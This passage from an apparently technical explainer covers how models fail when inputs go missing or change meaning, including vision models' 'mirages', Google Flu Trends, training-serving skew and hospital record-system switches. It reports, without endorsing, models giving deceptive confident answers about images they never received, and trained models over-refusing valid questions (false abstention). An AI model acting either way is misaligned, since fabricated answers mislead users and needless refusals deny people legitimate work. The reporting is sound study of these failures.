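Ahmed and colleagues applied both stages to ten models, some of them more than once with different random seeds, for a total of 15 training runs. They then tested each on 1,000 new questions, again in four versions. The models produced mirages on 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank and wrong images before training, and on 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged the answers and tended to count too many mirages. In a smaller sample, human reviewers put one model's rate at 39.4% before training and 11.8% after, compared with GPT-5.5's 44.8% and 13.9%, so the improvement does not depend on the judge.

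Most of the remaining mirages involved images that were of the expected type but didn't match the question. The table gives averages over four runs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

| Image shown | Mirages before training (%) | Mirages after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Wrong, of a different kind | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Wrong, of the same kind | 37.5 | 24.4 |

The image alone may not be enough to prevent some of these errors. If someone asks whether a chest X-ray shows a fracture and the software attaches another patient's chest X-ray, the question still fits the image. Even human reviewers disagreed about 46 of 140 responses to wrong images of the same kind. A hospital would do better to compare the patient numbers on the image and the request than to rely on the model.

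The main drawback of training was false abstention, where a model declines a question despite having a valid image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 2.6% of questions with valid images before training and an average of 14.8% afterwards, with runs ranging from 3.5% to 25.0%. The runs with the fewest mirages tended to have the most false abstentions. In the worst case, a run of another model, InternVL3-8B, declined 44.3% of questions with valid images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

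A developer can adjust the balance between false abstention and mirages after training by making the first word of the refusal less likely. In one run, this reduced false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from 6.0% to 10.3%. Most of the difference between two runs of the same model disappeared once the researchers set both to the same rate of false abstention.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often requests have bad images. Suppose one request in 100 does, with the three kinds of bad image equally common. For every 1,000 requests, the average Qwen run would produce about 3.6 fewer mirages and 121 more refusals of valid images. That may be acceptable if a refusal sends an X-ray to a radiologist who would have looked at it anyway, but the extra refusals would annoy most users of a shopping app.

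### Which training examples matter

Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples, using only the second stage, to find out what caused the improvement. All figures are percentages.

| Training examples | Mirages, all bad images | Mirages, blank | Mirages, wrong but same kind | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7 | 72.4 | 37.2 | 1.6 |
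| Valid images only | 96.4 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 0.0 |
| Valid and blank | 61.1 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 12.8 | 21.8 | 15.0 | 26.4 |
| All four versions | 6.1 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 22.2 |
| Valid, blank and random wrong images | 5.8 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 24.0 |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3 | 91.2 | 72.0 | 0.4 |

In the second row, additional training on correct pairs of questions and images more than doubled the mirage rate, while accuracy on valid images rose from 49.0% to 56.2%. A company that adapted a model to its own data this way and tested it only with valid images would see the improvement but miss the higher mirage rate.

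A model trained to decline in one situation did not reliably decline in others. Training with blank images eliminated mirages on blank images, but the model still answered over 90% of questions about wrong images. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images did not help with either blank or wrong images. For training, random wrong images worked as well as those chosen by type.

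The first stage has stronger theoretical support than the second, but it contributed little in the runs that allow a comparison. With the same random seed, the mirage rate was 6.1% with the second stage alone and 6.0% with both, but adding the first stage raised false abstention from 22.2% to 29.2%. The first stage alone raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6% on the main test. Ahmed and colleagues did not test the second stage alone on the other nine models, so the first stage may be more useful for some of them.

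When the researchers left one of the ten subject areas out of training, the trained model still produced mirages in that area less often than the original model did. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. But these tests again used blank or mismatched pictures, so they are weak evidence of how the model would handle a half-loaded scan or an outdated screenshot.

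### GPT-5 with the images removed

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks, including requests with missing images. To test the result, it removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. The older o3 model gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. The 9% rate seems to contradict the rates above 60% that Asadi and colleagues found for recent models, including members of the GPT-5 family.

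The two tests measured different things. OpenAI tested a reasoning model on one kind of image, in a situation that closely resembled its training. Phantom-0 covers 20 categories, and the researchers also ran versions of the models with little or no reasoning. Phantom-0's judge counted every confident answer that didn't mention the missing image, while OpenAI counted answers its grader classified as deceptive.

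OpenAI's later results suggest that the 9% was also fragile. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months after the first card, repeats the CharXiv test for two newer models and separates the prompts by how strictly they specify the answer's format.

| Model | Answered despite missing image, strict format (%) | Answered despite missing image, lenient format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3 | 34.1 |
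| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8 | 54.0 |

OpenAI explains that some prompts contained instructions such as "Only output an integer", and that GPT-5.2 prioritized following them over abstaining. This accounts for only part of the increase, because GPT-5.2 still answered 20 percentage points more often than GPT-5.1 when the format was lenient. The format made no difference for GPT-5.1.

Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Telling the original model to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. After both stages of training, the same instruction raised it only from 13.9% to 15.6%. Training can therefore keep a model abstaining despite such instructions, at least when the model is small and has been trained on many bad images.

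The results are compatible if the mirage rate depends heavily on the model version, the subject and the prompt. The 9% rate was measured on one model with one kind of question, so it may not hold for a different version. A strict output format can also hide a missing input, as Google's error code of -1 did. Developers can avoid this by reserving a separate value for "no usable image".

### Catching a mirage before the user reads it

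A missing upload is the easiest case to catch, because ordinary software can count the files before it calls the model. A blank image is nearly as easy, since its pixels hardly vary. A wrong image is harder because the software has to compare it with the question.

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks whether an image is relevant to a question. It uses CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text. CLIP processes an image in layers, and the detector measures how closely parts of the image match the question at each layer. The match tends to grow stronger in the later layers if the image is relevant and stays comparatively flat if it isn't.

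The study tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 19,004 pairs of questions and images. Three-quarters of the pairs had a bad image, and a model that answered one of these instead of declining produced a mirage. Without the detector, the mirage rate ranged from 57.3% of all pairs to the maximum possible 75.0%, so the models answered at least 76% of the questions they should have declined. The detector alone reduced the rate to 7.5% of all pairs, or one in ten of those with bad images. Combining it with other signals, including the model's own assessment of whether the image was relevant, lowered the rate to between 5.9% and 7.2%.

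The full system added only about 6% to the response time, but false abstention is again a concern. The detector alone correctly classified 83.5% of pairs as relevant, unrelated or blank. At that accuracy, it could have rejected up to 36% of the valid images, though some of its errors were probably confusions between blank and unrelated images.

Ahmed and colleagues compared their training with a similar detector on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both reduced mirages to 6.0%, and the detector rejected slightly fewer valid images. However, the trained model answered 45.4% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for the original model with the detector, which can discard answers but not improve them. Asking the original model to decide first whether the image supported the question cut mirages to 0.8%, but the model then declined 71.4% of the valid questions.

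None of these checks detects a model that receives the right image and ignores it. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this inside two open models. They asked each question with and without its image. They labeled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if the answer given without it was the same and used similar words. They labeled it as not mirage-like if, without the image, the model had said it couldn't answer. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, to predict the labels.

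The researchers used pairs of paraphrases about the same image that had opposite labels, to stop the probes from relying on the question's topic. Probes that read the main stream of activity while the model had the image were right 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes that used the difference between activity with and without the image were right 71% to 97% of the time. The second method has a built-in advantage because the labels also came from comparing the two conditions. It also requires running the model twice for every question.

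Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that some mirages occur because the model forms an internal representation of a false image, and others because it answers from the wording alone. Removing giveaway wording from the training data would help only with the second kind. Their evidence is that the probes worked best on radiology questions that are hard to answer from the text, but this is a correlation, and they did not test it by altering the models' internal activity. The labels are also uncertain, because a model that correctly reads a normal X-ray may give the same answer as it would with no X-ray, and the method would count that as a mirage.

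## Google's flu estimates and app store: data feeds that changed

A data feed can keep arriving on time and in the right format after its meaning has changed. Unlike a blank image or an error code, it still looks like normal input. Google's flu estimates failed this way because they relied on counts of web searches, which kept arriving while people's search habits changed. The estimates were publicly wrong for about two years. A model in Google's app store had a simpler problem. Its training data contained inputs that it never received in live use, and engineers found the fault by comparing two sets of records.

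### How searches became flu estimates

Each week, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but its figures appear one to two weeks late. In November 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the same share from web searches with a delay of about a day.

In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) calculated the weekly share of all US searches made up by each of the 50 million most common queries. They then tested how well each query on its own tracked the CDC's figures in nine regions, and added together the 45 that did best. A computer selected the queries without any information about what the words meant. All 45 had some connection with flu, but the top 100 also included searches about high school basketball, whose season falls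 at the same time of year.

The final model was

logit(P) = β0 + β1·logit(Q) + error

where P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries, and logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P/(1 - P). Ginsberg and colleagues fitted β0 and β1 to 128 weeks of data from each region. If β1 were 1, doubling the odds that a search is about flu would double the odds that a visit is for flu, and an estimate of 3% would become 5.8%. Q is the model's only input, so the estimate rises by the same amount whether more people are ill or more healthy people are worried.

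Over 42 later weeks, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. *Social media*, a 2021 review of outbreak surveillance, describes this as 97% accuracy, but correlation only measures how closely two series rise and fall together. Estimates that were always exactly double the CDC's figures would have a correlation of 1 with them.

Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic among healthy people, or the recall of a popular cold remedy, could inflate the estimates. They intended the system to prompt further investigation rather than replace the CDC's reports.

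### The missed wave of 2009

The first serious error was an underestimate. When a new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", spread through the United States in the spring of 2009, Flu Trends barely reacted. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) compared ten seasons of estimates with official data in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. The last column of the table shows Google's total for the outbreak divided by the official total, after subtracting the normal level for the time of year from both. A perfect system would score 1.

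| Outbreak (national figures) | Official peak (% of visits) | Flu Trends peak (%) | Google's total / official total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, original model | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| Autumn 2009, updated model | 7.7 | 7.1 | 0.74 |
| 2012–13 season, updated model | 6.1 | 10.6 | 2.68 |

The gap was widest in New York City, where flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits. Flu Trends' estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

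Staff from Google and the CDC looked for the cause in the search data. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, found that queries about complications of flu, such as the misspelled "pnumonia", made up 42% of the original model's search volume. During the pandemic, people searched for pneumonia and bronchitis much less than expected from the number of flu visits, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the official figures. The season may also have mattered, since people may describe flu differently in summer and winter. The CDC had supplied no data for weeks outside the flu season, so the original model had never trained on a summer outbreak.

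In September 2009, Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries, with symptom-related queries making up most of the search volume. For the first wave of the pandemic, the new model's correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.95, compared with 0.29 for the old model, but Google had included that wave in the new model's training data. The second wave is a fairer test because most of it came after training ended. In that wave, the new model's root mean square error was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the old model.

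Correlation was also an unreliable measure of the original failure. Cook and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.29 for the old model in the first wave, but Olson and colleagues calculated an R² of 0.91, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.95. The difference may be because Cook and colleagues started counting about a month earlier and left out the two weeks with the most media attention. Both teams agree that the old model's estimates were too low.

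### Two years of overestimates

The updated model's errors were mostly in the opposite direction. In the 2012–13 season, its estimates put the start of the epidemic eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late and 74% too high, although R² was still 0.90. Academic critics reported in 2014 that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in late August 2011, and by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season.

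When the error became news in early 2013, several researchers suggested that heavy media coverage of a severe flu season was to blame, according to *When Google got flu wrong* (Butler, 2013). Google's engineers agreed, writing in *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013) that the algorithm was susceptible to heightened media coverage. They had built a detector for sudden spikes in searches, but designed it for news stories that fade within a week, and in 2012–13 search volume stayed high all season. They had also left the model unchanged since 2009 because it had done well in the following years, although Cook and colleagues had described a plan to update it every year.

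Media coverage could explain why the estimates were too high at the Christmas peak, but it poorly explains why they were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, a period that includes two summers. The critics added that the model had still worked during earlier scares over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google had fitted the 2009 model to data from both periods.

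The critics thought changes to Google's search service were a more likely cause. In June 2011, Google announced that its results now suggested additional searches, so someone who looked up flu might be offered a search for flu treatments. In February 2012, it announced that searches for symptoms such as fever or cough would return possible diagnoses, which could lead people to look up how a cold differs from flu. Searches on both subjects rose and fell with Flu Trends' errors. If this explanation is right, Google changed the data Flu Trends relied on when it improved its search service.

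The timing fits the first change, which came two months before the run of overestimates the critics measured, but the evidence is only a correlation. Google never published the model's search terms, so the critics had to use another Google tool to find searches that matched the errors. Any other lasting change in how people search would fit about as well. Both causes may have contributed, since news coverage leads worried people to search and suggestions can lead each of them to search several times.

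### Refitting on official data

Unlike many deployed models, Flu Trends could be checked against official figures within two weeks. Its errors also tended to persist from week to week. If its estimate was two points too high in the latest week with official figures, the current estimate was probably too high as well, so a model that used those figures could subtract some of the error.

The critics tested this on weeks that they had not used for fitting. The average errors, in percentage points of doctor visits, were

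- 0.486 for Flu Trends alone
- 0.311 for a projection from older CDC figures and the time of year
- 0.232 for a model that combined these with Flu Trends' estimates and its recent errors

The critics found that extending the official flu figures forward was more accurate than Google's model, even when those figures were three weeks old. Adding the search data to this projection reduced its error by a quarter, so the searches still contained useful information.

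Another research team went further with a method that reselects the queries and refits the model every week, as soon as the CDC publishes a new figure. A query that stops tracking flu then loses its influence, even if nobody knows why it stopped. But the method can't correct itself until the official data arrive, so a sudden change in search behavior like that of spring 2009 would still distort the estimates for the first week or two. The method also cannot work where there is no official surveillance, which is where search-based estimates would add the most.

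*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that Google first responded by recalibrating the model for the 2013–14 season. Google then moved to add CDC data to its estimates, according to Medical Economics, and stopped publishing them in 2015. By then, some places had little reason to use a stand-alone estimate. Olson and colleagues note that New York City's own emergency department monitoring system was more accurate than Flu Trends and had the same delay of about a day.

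### Inputs that another team controls

Flu Trends relied on a search engine that other people at Google were constantly changing. The critics counted 86 changes that Google announced in June and July 2012. In a 2015 paper on the hidden difficulties of maintaining machine learning systems, Sculley and colleagues, also at Google, called this an unstable data dependency. The input's behavior can change over time, often because one team produces the input and another runs the model.

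Even correcting a data feed can do harm, as with the broken sound in the Facebook app. If a supplier's sales counts are always 20% too low, a model learns to multiply them by 1.25, and its estimates become 25% too high once the supplier fixes the counts. The team can avoid this by keeping a frozen version of the old feed until it has retrained the model, but it then has to maintain two versions, and the frozen one gradually goes out of date.

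Flaounas (2017), in *Beyond the technical challenges for deploying Machine Learning solutions*, describes the same difficulty at the software company Atlassian. Other teams usually own the data sources, and losing one can make the whole system useless. Atlassian's developers can use feature flags, which replace one service with another while the product is running, to fall back to a basic service until the source returns. Bayram and Ahmed (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, would call this resilience (the ability to recover from a failure) rather than robustness (the ability to stay accurate when the data are bad).

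### The app store's missing inputs

*TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes a platform that Google built for training, checking and running models. Google Play, an app store with more than a billion active users, was one of the first products to use it. When someone opens the store's homepage, the software picks a short list from over a million apps, and a model then scores each app on the list to decide the order.

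The platform let the Google Play team compare statistics for the training data and the logs of live requests from the same day. A few inputs were always present in the training data but always missing from the logs, a mismatch engineers call training-serving skew ("serving" means answering live requests). The usual accuracy test could not have revealed it, because developers normally test a model on examples held back from the training data, and those examples contained the inputs too.

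The team measured the effect with an A/B experiment, in which different users receive different versions of a product. Removing the mismatch raised the app install rate on the store's main landing page by 2%. Elsewhere in the paper, Baylor and colleagues call this a 2% increase in app installs, which could be mistaken for a figure covering the whole store. The increase is presumably relative, for example from 10 installs per 100 visits to 10.2. Baylor and colleagues don't give a margin of error, identify the inputs, or explain whether the team began supplying them in live use or removed them from training.

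Either repair would make sense. Restoring the inputs would let the model use what it had learned, and retraining without them would teach it to rely on the inputs it actually received, like the refitted model in the worked example at the start.

Skew can also arise when different programs prepare the training data and the live requests, and they calculate an input differently. To prevent this, Google's platform stores the calculations as part of the trained model, so the same ones are used in training and in live operation. Storing them does not help if a source stops supplying data to the live system.

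### A schema and a drift alarm

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors in the data can cancel out any improvement to the algorithm, so teams should treat the data as just as important as the algorithm. In practice, this means checking the data automatically before a model trains on them or uses them.

The basic tool is a schema, a written description of what the data should look like. For each input, the schema in Google's platform can specify

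- the type, such as whole number or text
- the minimum share of records that must contain it
- how many values each record may have
- which values are allowed

The software drafts the first schema from a sample of the data, and the team maintains it. When a record breaks a rule in the schema, the software describes the problem and proposes a schema change. The team can accept the change if the store has added a new category of app, but if a field that should hold numbers contains text, the team marks the field as faulty and investigates.

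Engineers can then compare training data with live data from the same day, which reveals skew, as it did at Google Play. They can also look for drift, a change over time, by comparing live data with earlier live data. One simple measure of drift is the largest change in any one value's share of a field. For a field that records each user's country, a team might set an alarm to go off when any country's share moves by 10 percentage points.

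| Value of the country field | Before (%) | Now (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 50 | 38 | -12 |
| Blank | 2 | 14 | +12 |
| All other countries | 48 | 48 | 0 |

The largest change is 12 points, so the alarm goes off. The equal and opposite movements suggest that some American users have lost their country label, perhaps because one version of the app has stopped sending it. If so, the fault affects 12 of every 50 American users, or 24%. But a fall in American traffic combined with a different fault could produce the same totals, so the team needs to know which explanation is right before acting, as in the music-streaming example.

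A schema rule would give a clearer message in this case. If the schema required a country in at least 95% of records, the alert would show that the share had fallen from 98% to 86%. Baylor and colleagues prefer alerts like this because an engineer can see at once what to fix, whereas an alert based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a single number for how much two distributions differ, gives little indication of where to look.

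A threshold in percentage points also avoids flagging tiny changes that have no practical effect. An ordinary significance test would flag them because, with a million records a day, random sampling moves a share of 50% by only about 0.05 points.

### What normal frequencies can hide

The same threshold can miss a complete loss of the input for a small group. If users in Portugal make up 1% of the total and all of them lose their country label, no share moves by more than one point, so the alarm stays off. To catch this, the team has to run the check separately for each group that matters, which multiplies the number of checks.

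A data field can change meaning without changing how often each value appears. If a country field switched from recording where users live to recording where they are, each country's share would hardly move at most times of year, but the field would be wrong for anyone traveling abroad. A hospital can cause the same problem by reusing an existing diagnosis code for a different condition.

An extreme case is a faulty join that gives each user the country of another, randomly chosen user. Each country's share stays the same, but the field becomes worthless. In the worked example, shuffling X2 in this way would raise the mean squared error from 1 to 9, the same error as filling in a default of -1. Google's platform can also calculate correlations between inputs, which would expose a shuffle because the country would no longer match the user's language.

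Newer systems have the same weakness. The people search that Li and colleagues tested in 2026 ignored a filter and returned well-formed records that would have passed a schema that checked only their format.

A drift alarm probably wouldn't have helped Flu Trends much either. Flu searches rise steeply every winter, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch the overestimates might also have gone off in accurate seasons. The effective check was to compare the estimates with the CDC's figures two weeks later, in size as well as correlation. Anyone could have done this throughout the 108 weeks.

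### The cost of false alarms

Large systems have so many inputs that they can raise false alarms every day, even if each input rarely triggers one. If 20,000 inputs each followed a normal distribution from day to day, a rule that flagged any value more than three standard deviations from its input's average would raise about 54 false alarms a day. Inputs that depend on one another would also trigger alarms together, so a public holiday could produce hundreds at once.

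Each alarm takes an engineer's time. If the system also blocks retraining until someone has investigated, a false alarm leaves an older model in use. The worst effect may be that people start ignoring the alarms. Baylor and colleagues found that teams at Google tended to switch off data checks that raised many false alarms or were hard to understand. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) report in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* that engineers at Meta silenced one set of noisy alerts and abandoned a tool whose thresholds they had to adjust by hand. Meta also had schema checks, but corrupted data still got through.

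Shankar and colleagues designed a method called GATE to raise fewer false alarms. It summarizes each day's data with six statistics per input, such as the average and the share of values present. It groups inputs that move together, so that it counts a fault affecting several of them only once. It then compares the day with individual earlier days, including weekends, because comparing it with a single long-run average would make every Saturday look abnormal.

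GATE, a method for flagging days whose data leads to worse predictions, was tested on two of Meta's recommendation systems. With each method's threshold set to catch 90% of those days, the share of alarms that were correct was on average 2.9 times as high for GATE as for an earlier method on the first system, and 1.3 times as high on the second. The data covered only about a month for each system, and under the strictest definition of a failure the first had about five bad days, so one day more or less could change the result noticeably. A day could also count as bad because users clicked less, which can happen when every input is correct.

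Teams may not want checks until something goes wrong. When Google's platform first included tests of each new model before release, no product team had asked for them and few turned them on. Teams could see the extra computing and configuration involved but not the benefit. They became eager to use the tests after a failure in live use that the tests would have prevented, and Baylor and colleagues planned to turn them on by default.

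In their experience, loose thresholds were enough for these tests because most bugs changed a model's measured quality dramatically. They acknowledge that this impression may be biased, since they may have missed subtler bugs.

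## Hospital models after record systems change

When a hospital replaces its record software, nurses keep measuring heart rate and blood pressure, but the new software stores the readings in different fields. A model built to read the old fields then receives no data from them. The measurements still exist, whereas in the case of Google's flu estimates the searches themselves had changed. The hospital can therefore restore much of the input by connecting the model to the new fields.

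### One intensive care unit, two record systems

In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues measured how much accuracy models can lose when a hospital changes its record system. They used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital covering 2001 to 2012. To protect patients' privacy, the database shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, so most researchers train and test on a mixture of years. Nestor and colleagues got permission to see the year of each stay, so they could train on earlier years and test on later ones.

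In 2008, the hospital changed its record software from CareVue to MetaVision. Heart rate moved from field 211 to field 220045, and the other raw fields changed in the same way.

The study covered 21,877 first stays in intensive care, each at least 36 hours long. The models used 181 laboratory results and vital signs from the first 24 hours to predict whether a patient would die in the unit (7.4% did) and whether the stay would exceed three days (47.1% did). More than 90% of the hourly values were missing even in normal operation, because staff order only some tests and repeat them infrequently. The software filled each gap with the last known value and added a missingness indicator and the time since the last measurement. A model could use these additions to detect that field 211 was empty, but not that heart rate was now recorded in field 220045.

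The table shows the largest drop in AUROC from 2003, the first test year, to any later year. For the first task, AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. "Grouped" refers to the remedy described below.

| Model | Death, raw fields | Death, grouped | Long stay, raw fields | Long stay, grouped |
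|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.11 | No fall |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| GRU-D (neural network for data with gaps) | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 | No fall |

These models had been retrained every year on all earlier records, but this could not prepare them for the switch because records from before 2008 used only the old fields. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new data, but most of the others did not recover quickly.

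The usual test, which mixes the years together, would have given little warning that performance would drop. In predicting death from raw fields, the random forest scored 0.82 on that test but averaged 0.76 over the years in their true order.

### Grouping fields by what they measure

To fix this, experts sorted the 181 fields into 68 clinical concepts, converted each group to common units and averaged the values. White blood cell count, for example, combined three fields from the old system with one from the new. For the random forest, this cut the largest fall in performance from 0.29 to 0.06 for predicting deaths and from 0.10 to 0.03 for predicting long stays.

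Grouping also made the models more accurate when the years were mixed. Logistic regression's score for predicting death rose from 0.71 to 0.85. One likely reason is that the mixed data were split between two sets of fields, so each raw field was empty for many patients.

Two automatic methods did less well than the expert grouping. Matching field names to a standard medical vocabulary helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but the random forest and the LSTM did not recover. Compressing the raw fields into 68 combined numbers did worse than using them unchanged. However, the expert grouping applies only to this database, so another hospital would have to build its own.

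Data from an old record system cannot always be matched exactly to data from a new one. In *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of troponin, a protein measured to detect heart attacks. Older tests were positive almost only after a heart attack, while newer, more sensitive tests can be positive in many conditions. If both were grouped as "troponin", the model's input would not show which test was used. They also cite a study of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, in which one in six diagnostic categories abruptly became at least 20% more or less common when the United States adopted new diagnosis codes. They recommend checking the mapping of fields before new software goes live, and retraining models whose data cannot be mapped directly.

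Zhuo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *BFHD*, propose a way to identify which measurements can be translated. They train one reversible network to convert the results of one clinical assessment into those of another and back, and keep only the measurements that it reconstructs within a chosen tolerance. The method requires results from patients assessed under both systems, so a hospital would have to collect them before switching off the old system.

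### Why a missing test is evidence

Field 211 in the Boston records became empty for reasons unrelated to the patients, but most gaps in medical records do depend on the patient. Doctors order a blood test when something about a patient worries them, so a missing test suggests that nobody was worried. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) reports that, among 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia, those with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients.

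A model can learn from which tests and treatments doctors order, and so copy their judgment. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers used only data from before patients received tests or treatment, the software did no better than chance. Early predictions have less information, which may explain part of the drop in performance, but a warning that depends on a doctor's suspicion tells the doctor little new.

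Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and doctors order a certain blood test only for the 200 they are worried about. A missing test then suggests that doctors were not worried about the patient. Relying on this pattern is dangerous when tests go missing for another reason.

| What the record shows | Patients | Number who deteriorate | Risk the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| High result | 100 | 40 | 40% |
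| Normal result | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| No test | 800 | 16 | 2% |

If the model raises an alert when the risk exceeds 20%, it flags the 100 patients with high results and catches 40 of the 66 who will deteriorate. If the link between the laboratory and the record system fails on a day with the same mix of patients, doctors order the same 200 tests but no results arrive. The model treats all 1,000 patients as untested and gives each a risk of 2%. It predicts 20 deteriorations when there will be 66 and raises no alerts, which staff could mistake for a day with few high-risk patients.

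Filling in the missing results with the typical mix of high and normal ones would cause the opposite error. Every patient would get a risk of 25%, the average among tested patients, and the model would raise 1,000 alerts.

A better solution is to record "ordered, but no result" separately from "not ordered". In past records, 50 of every 200 patients with an order deteriorated, so the hospital can assign a risk of 25% to anyone whose ordered result is missing. That would flag 200 patients and catch 50 of the 66 who deteriorate, but it would raise 150 false alarms instead of the usual 60. It works only if the record system still receives the orders during the outage.

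The model would also be wrong if the hospital began to test everyone. Even if all 800 previously untested patients had normal results, the model would raise its estimate of their risk from 2% to 10% and predict 80 deteriorations among them instead of 16.

### Indicators compared with imputation

*Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) tested similar situations with simulated patients. The model used one input, which was missing for about half of the 20,000 patients in the training data, mostly those at lower risk. One version set missing values to zero and added a missingness indicator, while the other used multiple imputation, which fills gaps with plausible values drawn at random. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the average error in predicted risk, in percentage points.

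| The input when the model is in use | With an indicator | With multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing for the same reasons as in training | 0.699 / -0.4 | 0.622 / -0.5 |
| Never missing | 0.663 / +10.4 | 0.663 / -4.2 |
| Missing for a random half of patients | 0.541 / -2.4 | 0.663 / -4.3 |
| Missing for everyone | 0.500 / -15.1 | Not possible |

The missing-data indicator works better than imputation while doctors keep ordering tests for the same reasons. With it, the model even outperformed one that had complete data, which scored 0.663, because the gaps reflected a risk factor that was not otherwise recorded. Imputation works better when the gaps become random. When the input disappears for everyone, as in the laboratory outage, the model with the indicator underestimates risk across the whole population.

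However, the 0.663 for imputation with random gaps is too favorable. A model missing its only input for half the patients can't normally rank patients as well as one with complete data. This one could because the imputation also used each patient's outcome, which a doctor would not yet know.

Publishing a model can change why values are missing. If a doctor learns that ordering a cholesterol test raises a patient's risk score, she may order it for different patients, and a missing test then no longer gives the same information as it did in the training data. Groenwold expects this to be more likely with a printed score chart, which shows the inputs, than with software that calculates the risk in the background.

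### Filling gaps at the bedside

A hospital often has to fill in missing data within seconds, for one patient at a time. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes software that runs while a patient is under anesthesia and calculates the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The doctor can't ask the patient for a missing answer then, so the software has to estimate it. *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings* (2012) describes an early strategy for making such estimates from facts that are always available when an operation starts, such as age and whether the patient will go home the same day.

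Multiple imputation is hard to use this way because it usually requires access to the original training data. Regression imputation, which estimates the missing input from the others, as in the worked example, is simpler because the hospital can store the formula with the model.

Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, compared these methods in 864 simulated settings. When values could be missing in use, regression imputation did about as well as multiple imputation, provided the developer left the outcome out of the imputation formula. Missing indicators helped slightly when missingness itself was informative. They made predictions worse when missingness in the training data depended on the outcome and the hospital then required complete data in use, because the model had learned to rely on a pattern of missing values that no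 longer existed.

Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, simulated 600 combinations of settings and found that a model predicts best when its developer filled gaps in the training data the same way the hospital will. If the hospital fills gaps with the average, for example, a model developed with any other imputation method predicts risk less reliably. A developer who tests a model on carefully imputed data also learns little about how it will perform in a hospital that uses averages.

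Two other approaches make the model depend less on any one input. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) describes models trained to rely less on inputs that are often missing. This should help with routine gaps, but the training would not reduce the model's reliance on an input that was always present, so the model would be unprepared if that input suddenly disappeared.

The other approach is to train the model with some inputs missing. Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning with robustness to missing data*, trained a COVID-19 detector on one Dutch hospital's patients while randomly hiding some of its 28 inputs (27 laboratory tests and a chest X-ray score). At a second hospital, the detector had an AUROC of 0.924 with all the inputs, 0.919 with a set of seven and 0.909 with a set of six. The researchers chose both sets partly for their known usefulness,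 so an outage that removed the most informative tests could lower performance more.

### Correcting for a change in recording

Indicators and imputation both require the hospital to know which values are missing. Often it doesn't, as with the incomplete vaccination records. Zhou and colleagues designed a correction for missingness shift in this situation.

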